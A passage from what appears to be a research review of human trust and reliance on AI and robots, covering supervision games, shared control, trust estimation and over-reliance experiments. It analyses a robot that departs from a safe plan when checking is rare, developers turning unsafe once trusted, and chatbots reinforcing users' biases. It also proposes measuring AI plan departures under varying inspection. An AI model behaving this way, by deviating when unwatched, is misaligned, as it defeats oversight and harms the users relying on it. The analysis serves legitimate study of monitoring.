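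The supervisor can read the robot's plan in advance, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither. The table shows the payoffs when the supervisor objects to the single trip, with the robot's payoff first.

| Robot's plan | Supervisor reads the plan | Supervisor watches | Supervisor does neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One trip | −23.54, −1.84 | −26.54, −9.50 | −13.54, −20 |
| Two trips | −17.80, −0.95 | −17.80, −8.00 | −17.80, 0 |

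No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the supervisor never checks, the robot makes one trip. The supervisor should then read the plan, which makes two trips better for the robot. Once the robot reliably makes two trips, the supervisor has no reason to check. The game does have an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random, but the robot would still make the risky single trip about 5% of the time. Sengupta and colleagues reject this equilibrium because it doesn't guarantee safety.

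Their solution is for the supervisor to check just often enough that the safe plan is always better for the robot. If the supervisor reads the plan with probability q, the robot's average cost for the single trip is 13.54 + 10q. This exceeds the safe plan's cost of 17.80 when q is above 0.426. Sengupta and colleagues call this threshold the trust boundary. A supervisor who only watches the robot has to do so about 33% of the time, at an average cost of 2.6, compared with 0.40 for reading the plan.

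However, this calculation assumes the robot knows that its supervisor would object. If the robot thinks there is an even chance that the supervisor would accept the single trip, as in the example, its expected loss from being checked is halved, and the supervisor has to read the plan 85% of the time. The supervisor can therefore skip far fewer checks in exactly the situation the game is meant to describe.

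In an experiment, 32 graduate students divided an hour between monitoring a robot and grading papers for pay. The best choice was to monitor for just under 20 minutes. On the first of five trials, 5 students came close, 18 monitored for longer and 9 for less time. Feedback moved most of them closer, but Zahedi reports that their choices still differed significantly from the best one on the last trial.

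In a second experiment with 26 other students, Zahedi told half of them the minimum number of steps to monitor. By the last of seven rounds, the average number of steps this group monitored did not differ significantly from that minimum, while the other group's average did. People can evidently follow such advice. Neither experiment tests whether the game describes the robot's behavior correctly, because the researchers programmed the robot to respond to monitoring as the theory assumes.

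### What the supervisor believes about the robot

How much checking seems necessary depends on what the supervisor thinks the robot can do. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Theory of Trust*, derive trust from these beliefs. The person considers several possible descriptions of the robot, M, each with a probability. As in the definition by Jacovi and colleagues, trust is relative to a contract, such as making coffee within a certain time. It rises with the probability that the person gives to the robot keeping the contract:

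P(kept) = Σ P(kept | M) × P(M)

Suppose a robot has to make coffee, but the coffee powder is on a high shelf. The supervisor considers four cases equally likely: the robot can reach the shelf, it can't get any powder, it has a tool for reaching high places, or it has to fetch powder from another office. If the chances of making coffee in time in these cases are 95%, 0%, 60% and 25%, P(kept) is 45%. Learning that the robot has some way to get powder rules out the second case and raises P(kept) to 60%.

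Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when P(kept) equals the robot's true chance of keeping the contract. If the robot has the tool, a P(kept) of 60% is appropriate, even though the supervisor still doesn't know which of the three remaining descriptions is true. Trust based on a poor understanding of the robot can therefore be appropriate for one task and wrong for the next.

To test the theory, researchers told 42 people about a robot with a task and several possible settings, only some of which allowed it to succeed. They then ruled out some settings. When this was good news about the robot's chances of success, 20 of 21 people reported more trust, and the average rise was statistically significant. When it was bad news, 17 of 21 reported less trust, but the average fall was not significant (p = 0.16).

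The theory probably did better than this suggests. The degrees of freedom show that the researchers compared each group's ratings before and after the news as if they came from different people, which makes changes harder to detect. If rises and falls were equally likely, 17 or more falls out of 21 would occur less than 1% of the time. The questionnaire also counted predictability as part of trust, and someone who is sure a robot will fail can predict its behaviour well.

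### Users who shape what the system learns

In the models so far, users respond to a system by checking it or refusing to use it. When a system learns from its users, they can also change their behaviour to influence what it learns. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models this as a game in which a platform commits to an algorithm and the user then decides how to respond to its recommendations. A naive user picks the best response to each item, while a strategic user picks the responses that lead to the best recommendations in the long run. Cen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which over half of users said they consciously did the latter on online platforms.

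Their example is a film service that recognizes three types of user: those who watch only horror, only comedy, or anything. Suppose someone likes 80% of the horror films and 20% of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service classifies her as someone who watches anything and shows her an even mix, of which she likes half. If she never clicks on a comedy, it shows her almost only horror, and she likes about 80% of that. The service benefits too, because it earns money from clicks.

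But the service's records now suggest that she dislikes every comedy. If it later switches to an algorithm that shows less violent content, these records will be misleading, because she chose her clicks to suit the old algorithm. Cen and colleagues also prove that a more detailed set of user types, which would normally help the service, can reduce its earnings when users are strategic.

Cen and colleagues call an algorithm κ-trustworthy if it gives users no reason to act strategically and guarantees them an average payoff of at least κ. Their suggestions for getting closer to this include letting users choose between algorithms and giving them a way to say what they want. The model assumes users know exactly how the algorithm works, which few people do. Cen and colleagues expect mistaken ideas about the algorithm to distort the data further.

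Strategic behaviour is also a problem for models such as OPTIMo that infer trust from takeovers. A driver who trusts her car might take over at a junction to teach it to brake earlier, and the model would wrongly count the takeover as a sign of distrust.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In the main model by Bashir and colleagues, strategies spread because people copy others who do better. In their finite-population version, this tendency is weak. A user who meets someone earning 0.5 points more copies them 51% of the time, so better strategies spread only through a small advantage repeated over many encounters.

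The larger problem is that the model makes sense only for hidden harms, such as a leak of personal data, and people can't take these into account when they compare their results. If users noticed the harm from unsafe AI as it happened, they could stop using the product without having to check it. When the harm is hidden, the user who never checks will look the most successful. Imitation may then spread careless use even where the model predicts that it should die out. Learning from one's own results has the same weakness.

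Both evolutionary models also assume that checks are always right. In the example with equal harm, suppose each check has only a 10% chance of detecting unsafe AI, and the user stops for good once it is detected. An unsafe developer then keeps a user who checks every round for about 6.5 rounds instead of one. This makes checking less useful, so never checking becomes better once 64% of developers are safe, rather than 86%. False alarms also lower this threshold. If 10% of checks wrongly report a safe system as unsafe and the user skips the next round each time, it falls from 86% to 78%. Real checks of AI are likely to make both errors, because a safe system sometimes gives a wrong answer and an unsafe one usually gives acceptable answers.

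In the model of Bashir and colleagues, developers are either safe or unsafe throughout, which excludes the main danger that Han and colleagues identified, a partner who behaves well until trusted. Users who check less after three safe rounds therefore take no risk. If a developer could turn unsafe after the third round, with B = 4, c = 0.5 and v = 0.1, it would average 2.4 points per round from trusting users, less than the 3.5 for staying safe. It would gain by switching only if these users checked less than about 4% of the time. The trusting strategy therefore still works in this case, as long as users keep checking occasionally.

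This result does not hold when the relationship has a known end. A developer who is safe for nine rounds and unsafe in the tenth earns 0.4 points more than one who is always safe, and users have no later round in which to respond. The model also treats the cost of checking as fixed, although developers might make their products harder to check.

### Data that could confirm or refute the models

An experiment could test the users' half of the theory by giving participants AI tools from several suppliers, charging them for each check, and varying the price and the share of safe suppliers. With the payoffs in the example, the theory predicts that people will stop checking altogether when more than 93% of suppliers are safe. Between 50% and 93%, it predicts that they will check every round at first and then suddenly check much less. A gradual decline would fit the Beta model better. Participants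 would also rate their trust. If a higher price reduced checks but left the ratings unchanged, that would be strong evidence against defining trust as checking less. Showing only some participants what others had earned would reveal how much people imitate.

The claims about developers are more important but harder to test, because they require data on what companies spend on safety, how likely they are to be fined and how often their customers check. Usage records from deployed AI systems could provide the data on checking. The theory predicts that companies which already have many customers will stay safe even when those customers stop checking, provided penalties exceed the cost of safety. If penalties are lower, safety should decline as checks become rarer. Companies that kept paying for safety despite small penalties and inattentive customers would show that something else matters, perhaps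 their reputation or their staff's standards.

To find out whether users act strategically, researchers could show two groups the same recommendations and tell only one group that the system learns from their responses. Any difference in what the groups click on would be strategic. To test the supervision game, researchers need a machine that they haven't programmed to behave as the game predicts. They could tell an AI system how likely it is that someone will inspect its plan, vary that probability and count how often the system departs from the approved plan. The theory predicts a sudden drop in departures at the trust boundary. If departures instead fell gradually as inspections became more likely, nothing short of inspecting every plan would guarantee that the system followed the safe plan.

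## When human and machine act as one system

In the models so far, a machine gives advice or starts to act, and a person then decides how to respond. In other systems, the person and the machine act at the same time. A driver and a lane-keeping controller turn the same wheels, and a worker guides a robot arm that is also steering itself. A prosthetic hand or a brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands, may complete a movement that its user has only begun. The person can't accept or reject the machine's contribution, because it is already part of the movement. Reliance is then a matter of degree, based on how much of the movement comes from the machine and how hard the person works against it.

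### Sharing the controls

Many of these systems use an equation that appears in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025):

output = α × machine's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The person has full control at α = 0, and the machine does at α = 1. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies the same equation to steering angles.

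Suppose the car's camera misses a cone in the road. The driver steers 8° to the left, while the controller steers 2° to the right to keep the car in its lane. If the controller's weight α is 0.3, the wheels turn 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 2 = 5° to the left. If α is 0.7, they turn only 1° to the left. If the car needs 4° to clear the cone, it will hit the cone when α is 0.7.

A compromise between two commands can also be worse than either one. If the driver steers 5° left around an obstacle and the controller steers 5° right, equal weights send the car straight into it. Averaging two estimates of a house price, by contrast, usually gives a sensible figure.

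Engineers use various rules to set α. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), α rises with the robot's confidence about what the person is trying to do, up to a maximum of 0.8, so that the person always keeps some control. With that maximum in the cone example, the two commands would cancel exactly and the car would drive straight on, so the driver would have to steer much harder to avoid the cone. *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control* (2020) multiplies confidence about the person's intention by confidence in the robot's own abilities. A robot that is 90% confident about the goal but only 50% confident in its sensors and hardware gets an α of 0.45. The assistive robot in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics* lets users set α themselves at any point in the task.

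The co-driving controller adjusts its share of control according to whether its steering agrees with the driver's. It multiplies the driver's steering angle by its own and adds up the products over the last few moments. If the total is positive, the two are steering in the same direction and the controller gains weight; if it is negative, they are in conflict and the driver gets most of the control. This works in the cone example, where the product is 8 × (−2) = −16. It would fail if the driver fell asleep and drifted left while the controller steered right, because the sleeping driver would gain control. It would also fail if both followed the same misleading lane marking, because the controller would gain weight when both were wrong.

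### Letting trust set the weight

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) lists models of mutual trust between human and robot as one way to adjust the weight. The simplest version would set α to an estimate of the person's trust, from 0 to 1. If the driver's trust is 0.3 but the car estimates it at 0.7, the wheels turn 1° instead of 5° and the car hits the cone. An estimate that is too low causes harm when the controller is right and the driver is wrong.

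A simple calculation gives the average cost of such mistakes. Suppose a person and a robot arm both aim for a target, and their errors are independent and average zero. If v_H and v_M are the average squared errors of the human and the machine, the average squared error of the combined movement is

(1 − α)² × v_H + α² × v_M

This is smallest at α* = v_H / (v_H + v_M), and any other weight adds (v_H + v_M) × (α − α*)².

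If the person typically misses by 2 cm and the robot by 1 cm, the best weight on the robot is 0.8 and the typical error is 0.89 cm. If the person's trust is also 0.8 but the system's estimate of it is off by 0.13, the typical error rises only to about 0.94 cm. If the person's trust is 0.3 and the system estimates it perfectly, the typical error is 1.43 cm. In this example, badly calibrated trust adds much more error than an imprecise estimate of trust does.

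The best weight depends on how accurate the machine is compared with the person, and trust is at most indirect evidence of that. But the calculation assumes that people give the same command whatever the weight is, and someone who distrusts the arm may push against it. Trust may still be worth estimating to predict this resistance, though a designer could base the weight mainly on the two accuracies.

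The weight can affect trust in turn. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), 24 people guided a robot along a path by remote control. They trusted it more when it had more autonomy and they had less control. Trust was also lower when tracking errors were larger (a correlation of −0.56), which the researchers interpret as people losing trust in the robot when they struggled. But this correlation pools the two levels of autonomy, so more autonomy may have separately reduced errors and raised trust. If trust sets the weight and a higher weight raises trust, a system could drift towards full automation even if the machine became no more accurate.

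### Estimating trust from the body

A controller that adjusts α during a movement can't interrupt it to collect a trust rating, so researchers have tried to estimate trust from sensor data.

In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) had 12 people supervise a simulated system that judged whether satellite data showed troop movements. The system was right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others. Sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, gaze, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. A model used these signals, along with participants' clicks and background questionnaires, to estimate their trust every 45 seconds. On trials not used to fit the model, its estimates had a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 and accounted for about 64% of the variation in participants'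 trust ratings.

Some of this success may reflect differences between participants rather than changes in each person's trust. Some participants gave high ratings throughout, and others low ones. The model fitted to all the data kept 14 background items, enough to give each of 12 people their own average. The trials held out for testing came from the same people, and Rindfuss and colleagues call for tests on new participants.

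In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) used a similar task with 10 people and recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). They fitted each model separately to each person and tested it on that person's other trials.

| Model | Correlation with trust ratings | Typical error |
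| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonlinear, trust carries over in time | 0.60 | 0.123 |
| Linear, trust carries over in time | 0.49 | 0.128 |
| Linear, each moment separate | 0.36 | 0.170 |

Most of the reduction in error came from letting trust carry over from one moment to the next. The nonlinear model followed changes in trust better than the linear one, but the difference in their typical errors was not statistically significant. Its estimates also used brain activity recorded after the moment being estimated, which a live system wouldn't have, so it may be less accurate in real use.

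It isn't clear that sensors predict trust better than simpler methods do. Guo and Yang's Beta model had a smaller typical error (0.072) without sensors, though it was tested on a different task and was given a real trust rating every ten trials. A sensor study should at least show that its model predicts trust better than a running count of successes and failures.

Other projects use different signals. *PPTP* (2025) combines heart, skin and muscle signals with a measure of how well a person and a robot perform construction tasks. It sorted trust into three levels with over 80% accuracy and into seven levels with 74.3% accuracy. *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* found that connections between brain regions predicted changes in trust better than activity within regions. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* looks for signs of over-trust and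 under-trust in the gaze of people supervising automation.

These signals also respond to things other than trust. Skin and heart measures mostly reflect stress, which a trusted partner is supposed to reduce. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, therefore expects them to work best in stressful situations and doubts that they will ever be more than moderately correlated with trust. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* warns that no single signal is perfectly reliable and suggests that robots watch for behaviour such as double-checking.

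### Trust within a single movement

A robot can also estimate a person's trust from its own performance. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) adapted the Beta model to a robot arm that carries a tile past an obstacle. Their version updates trust at each of the 20 steps in a movement, instead of only after the task has succeeded or failed. Each update uses a score r between −1 and 1 that the robot learns from a person's demonstrations. A step that scores above a fitted threshold adds 3.79 × r to the total for good experiences, and any other step adds 4.54 × e^|r| to the total for bad ones. Both totals give less weight to older experience.

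Dagdanov and colleagues interpret the larger weight on failures as support for earlier findings that failures affect trust more than successes. The difference is greater than it appears from the two weights alone. A good step with a score of 0.5 adds 1.9, while a bad step with a score of −0.5 adds 7.5. Every bad step adds at least 4.54, which is more than the best possible good step adds.

In five test runs, the new model's estimates missed the reported trust by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for the original. The original was closer on the first two runs, both successful, and the new model was closer on the other three. All the ratings came from one 25-year-old man who had worked with robots before. He rated his trust only at the end of each run, so the ratings can't show whether it changed during the first run as the model estimated, falling from 16% to below 10%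 and then recovering to 21%. The robot did not yet use the estimates to change its behaviour.

### When a tool becomes part of the mind

Some philosophers think that a close enough connection makes a tool part of its user's mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They base this on four features of the case:

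- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

They are unsure whether the last one is necessary, but think that the others are crucial.

Automatic endorsement seems to conflict with calibrated trust. A calibrated user doubts a system when it is likely to be wrong, but Otto doesn't doubt his notebook at all. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks there, and nothing in the way he uses the notebook would help him catch the error before he arrives.

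*Shifting boundaries, extended minds* describes a related objection by the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argued that a notebook is much easier to damage or sabotage than a memory, though he later softened this view. Clark and Chalmers had pointed out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too, and that this possibility doesn't deprive her of her beliefs. Their answer is weaker for an AI assistant, because developers often change an assistant overnight for every user.

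The conflict is partly about what "trust" means. *Contextual Trust* (2023) summarises the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account, in which trusting something means being strongly disposed to stop deliberating about it. Otto trusts his notebook in this sense. A person who trusts a system in Lee and See's sense can have a good opinion of it and still check its work.

One reply is that AI isn't part of the mind when people use it well. According to *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark himself thought that access to Google wasn't enough to extend the mind, because people evaluate what they find there. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about language models, arguing that a good user consults them without automatically endorsing their output. It instead uses the term "AI extenders", from Hernández-Orallo and Vold, for systems that add to a person's abilities whether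 or not the person automatically endorses their output. Extenders carry their own risks, including dependency and manipulation.

Other writers accept that AI can extend the mind but want people to manage the connection carefully. Clark takes this position in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) and, according to *Doom Researching* (2026), calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading a person's own. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that trust in such an AI must be structured, or people will gradually hand over their judgement of what is credible to a mechanism they can't inspect. In *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (2025), Oliveira proposes maintainability as a further condition for counting a tool as part of the mind.

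The conflict is also smaller than it looks. An ideal decision-maker would endorse the AI's answers automatically if the AI were better than the person on every kind of case. Clark and Chalmers allow that someone can meet their conditions in a single domain, as a diner might with a waiter who remembers the diner's favourite dishes. A person could test an assistant on unit conversions, find it dependable, and endorse those answers automatically while still checking its legal advice.

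Automatic endorsement can stop being the best policy when the AI's error rate changes. Suppose a wrong answer loses 20 points and a check, which always finds the error, deducts 0.5 points. If 1% of answers are wrong, checking saves only 0.2 points per answer and isn't worthwhile. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, checking saves 1 point and becomes worthwhile, but someone who never checks has no way of finding out. Staying calibrated therefore requires occasionally checking answers that seem fine, even where automatic endorsement is otherwise the best policy.

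### Recovering the missing judgement

The reliance level is the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. It is undefined if the person never forms a separate judgement. For example, a writer who accepts a suggested ending to a sentence may never have had another ending in mind.

Shared control has this problem too, even though the system records the person's command, because that command is already a response to the machine. In the cone example with α = 0.3, the driver steered 8° and the wheels turned 5°. Perhaps the driver wanted 8° and the controller reduced the steering angle. Or perhaps they wanted 5° and steered harder because they expected the controller to pull the other way. The recording is the same in both cases, but with the controller off, the driver would steer 8° in the first case and 5° in the second.

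Researchers could therefore switch the assistance off at random moments while the machine continues to compute what it would have done. Let d be the share of unassisted cases in which the person's choice differs from the machine's hidden one, and m the share of assisted cases in which the final choice matches the machine's. If people keep any choice that the machine agrees with, then m = (1 − d) + d × γ, where γ is the reliance level, so

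γ = 1 − (1 − m) / d

If a writer's text differs from the suggestion 40% of the time when the suggestion is hidden and 10% of the time when it is visible, the reliance level is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 75%. This calculation doesn't require asking the writer for a separate judgement.

It is probably safe to assume that people keep their answer when the machine agrees with them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that participants changed their answer in only 0.3% of such cases. The method gives an average over many cases, so it can't show whether a person relied on the machine in any particular one. People may also behave differently when help suddenly disappears. *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* included whole rounds without autonomy, which are easier to run than removing help at random moments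 but give people a chance to adjust.

Sudden removal would be dangerous in a moving car or with a prosthetic hand holding a hot drink. A safer version would make small random changes to α and measure whether the person compensates. If users set α themselves, as they do with the assistive robot, their setting directly records how much control they hand over. That choice will depend on how tired they are and how much they enjoy being in control, as well as on trust.

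None of the trust experiments described here involved a prosthesis, an exoskeleton or an implant, so their accuracy figures may not apply to such devices. With a brain-computer interface, the "person's command" in the shared-control equation is itself a guess that software makes from brain signals. When the movement goes wrong, the user may not know whether to blame that guess, the machine's assistance or their own concentration, and a single trust rating can't separate these causes. People may also use an implant all day for years, while the trust experiments lasted for minutes or a few sessions. The experiments therefore provide the least evidence about trust in devices that are always there, which are the ones Clark and Chalmers's account fits most easily.

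### Judgements that change each other

Glickman and Sharot asked people for their own answers before showing them the AI's. They found that earlier contact with the AI changes these first answers, which are therefore not a fixed baseline.

In their first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The same network was 96% accurate when they trained it on correct labels. The network amplified people's bias because their answers were so inconsistent that leaning towards the more common label improved its predictions. When it was trained on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad"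 every time.

Another 50 people judged faces alone, then saw the biased network's answer and could change their own. They switched in 33% of disagreements. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for those faces, also drifted toward "more sad", from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with human answers in place of the network's, and with false labels. The table shows how often people switched when they disagreed with the other party, and how their first answers changed.

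| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when they disagreed | "More sad", first to last block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | AI | 33% | 51% to 61% |
| AI | Human | 17% | 51% to 55% |
| Human | AI | 32% | 49% to 55% |
| Human | Human | 11% | No significant change |

Switching depended mostly on whether people thought they were dealing with an AI, while the drift in their own judgement depended on both the label and the answers themselves. Participants didn't learn which answers were correct, so adopting the bias of a supposedly better judge was not unreasonable.

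This drift is a problem for measures of reliance. Suppose a person and an AI at first disagree on 39 of 100 cases, and the person switches to the AI's answer in 13 of them. After months of contact, they disagree on 30 and the person switches in 10. The reliance level is one third both times, but the share of final answers that match the AI's has risen from 74% to 80%. The reliance level leaves out the AI's extra influence on the person's first answers. Randomly removing assistance has the same weakness, since it measures what the person does alone after any change the AI has already caused. Measuring the full effect would require a comparison group that has never used the system.

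In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. They then chose how much weight to give their own estimate and the AI's, before seeing the AI's. The joint answer follows the shared-control equation, with the person setting the weight. If the person's estimate is 53%, the AI's is 73% and the person gives their own a weight of 40%, the joint answer is 0.4 × 53 + 0.6 × 73 = 65%. Because participants hadn't yet seen the AI's estimate, the weight reflected their general opinion of the AI, and they could not have copied its estimate for that trial.

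Glickman and Sharot compared three algorithms. One was always right, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one made large random errors. After working with the biased algorithm, people overestimated by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 at the start. In a follow-up with 50 people who used only that algorithm for five blocks, their overestimate reached 5 points. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was equal. Asking people how much they rely on a system may therefore miss the most harmful influence.

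A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32% of the time before seeing such pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

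Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect in which small errors grow into large ones. Their face experiment covers one cycle, from people to an AI to other people. They did not train a new AI on the more biased answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off. They also leave open how long the changes last.

A chatbot conversation can complete the loop in minutes because each reply depends on what the user has just said. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a chatbot's tendencies and a user's cognitive biases can reinforce each other in this way, strengthening harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and deepening their isolation. Their framework is theoretical, but researchers could test it by giving some users a chatbot that sees the whole conversation and others one that sees only the latest message. If the loop matters, beliefs should become more extreme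 in the first group, even when the two chatbots give equally agreeable answers to any single message.

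## Experiments on over-reliance and under-reliance

In most experiments on reliance, participants answer questions to which the researchers know the answers, and an AI gives them advice. The researchers count how often participants follow it. In some of these experiments, people accept wrong answers from the AI, while in others they overrule an AI that is more accurate than they are. The result depends heavily on when participants see the advice and how often it is wrong.

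### When people see the advice

Schemmer and colleagues used the answer-first design, in which participants commit to an answer before they see the advice. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show they had read its explanation.

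Other experiments show the AI's advice together with the question, as a lot of real software does. The researchers then don't know what people would have answered alone, so they can't calculate a reliance level. They can only report the share of answers that match the AI's, a cruder measure that makes reliance look higher.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice also changes what people do, as it did for Fogliato's participants. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier research in which people followed wrong advice less often if they had already made their own decision. But in that paper's own experiment, people who answered first followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw it immediately, perhaps because the AI explained why its answer was better than theirs.

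In a third design, participants see advice only if they ask for it, as with a chatbot. A participant who asks about 50 of 100 questions and accepts 45 of the answers follows 90% of the advice she sees, but takes only 45% of her answers from the AI. She probably asks when she is unsure, so researchers can infer little from the 90% about what she would do with advice on the other 50 questions.

### Questions chosen to make the AI fail

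Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent a wrong answer.

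In the first experiment, people without AI said "I don't know" or left the answer blank 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also varied payment. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. Each table cell gives the figure without AI, then with AI.

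| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, advice on request | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 2, advice on request | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| 3, advice on request | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 3, advice on request | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

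People with AI got fewer answers right even though they attempted more questions, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right alone. They were also much more confident. In experiment 2, average confidence without payment was 76 out of 100 for people with AI and 30 for people without it.

Payment made people more careful. In experiment 3, it reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and helped participants with AI get more answers right. Judging by the reported figures, paid participants with AI still lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

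Experiments 3 and 4 give some idea of how much it matters whether people have to ask for advice or see it automatically. Without payment, people who had to ask got 11% right and people who saw the advice automatically got 7%. Most of this gap may exist because the first group asked for advice on only about 88% of the questions. If they got the usual 28% right on the rest, they got about 9% right on the questions where they saw advice, which is close to the other group's 7%. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments had different participants, and people may have skipped the advice when they already knew the answer.

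Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions on which it would fail. Under the study's payments, a participant who thought the AI had a 60% chance of being right would expect to gain 2 cents by accepting its answer and nothing by saying "I don't know". That belief was defensible, since the researchers checked three leading models and found that they were often right on every question except the hardest. By the standard of strategy-graded reliance, many of these participants may have made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. The rise in confidence fits this reading, because people who think they have consulted a good source should be more confident.

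### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. Their three experiments used an AI that was wrong only about half the time and seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

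In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. On each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be faulty, including questions on which they did not consult it.

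The 80% figure exaggerates how much people relied on the chatbot, because many would have given the tempting answer without it. The earlier calculation for shared control can correct for this by comparing assisted answers with unassisted ones. If people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as the people working alone, and all the unassisted mistakes were the tempting answer, the reliance level is 1 − 0.202/0.458 = 56% for wrong advice and 1 − 0.073/0.542 = 87% for right advice. People apparently told right advice from wrong better than 93% and 80% suggest, but when the chatbot was wrong, they still gave up more than half of the right answers they would have given alone.

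Confidence rose more than accuracy when people had the chatbot. They rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and their accuracy averaged about 51%, compared with 46%. People who reported more trust in AI on a questionnaire consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of them.

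The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. On questions without the chatbot, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 47% for participants without a time limit. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how well people separated right advice from wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender. However, these participants were also right much more often without the chatbot (64.2% against 42.4%). A faulty chatbot lowered their accuracy to 45.5% and the control group's to 30.7%, so each group lost between 28% and 29% of its right answers.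 By this measure, participants with incentives and feedback thought harder but were no better protected from the AI's mistakes, although the comparison is imprecise because each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

### What wrong answers alone can't measure

An experiment in which the AI is always wrong can't show whether people rely on it too much overall. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on yes-or-no questions, the AI is right in a share p of these disagreements, and the person follows it with probability γ whether it is right or wrong. The person's share of right answers is

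γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

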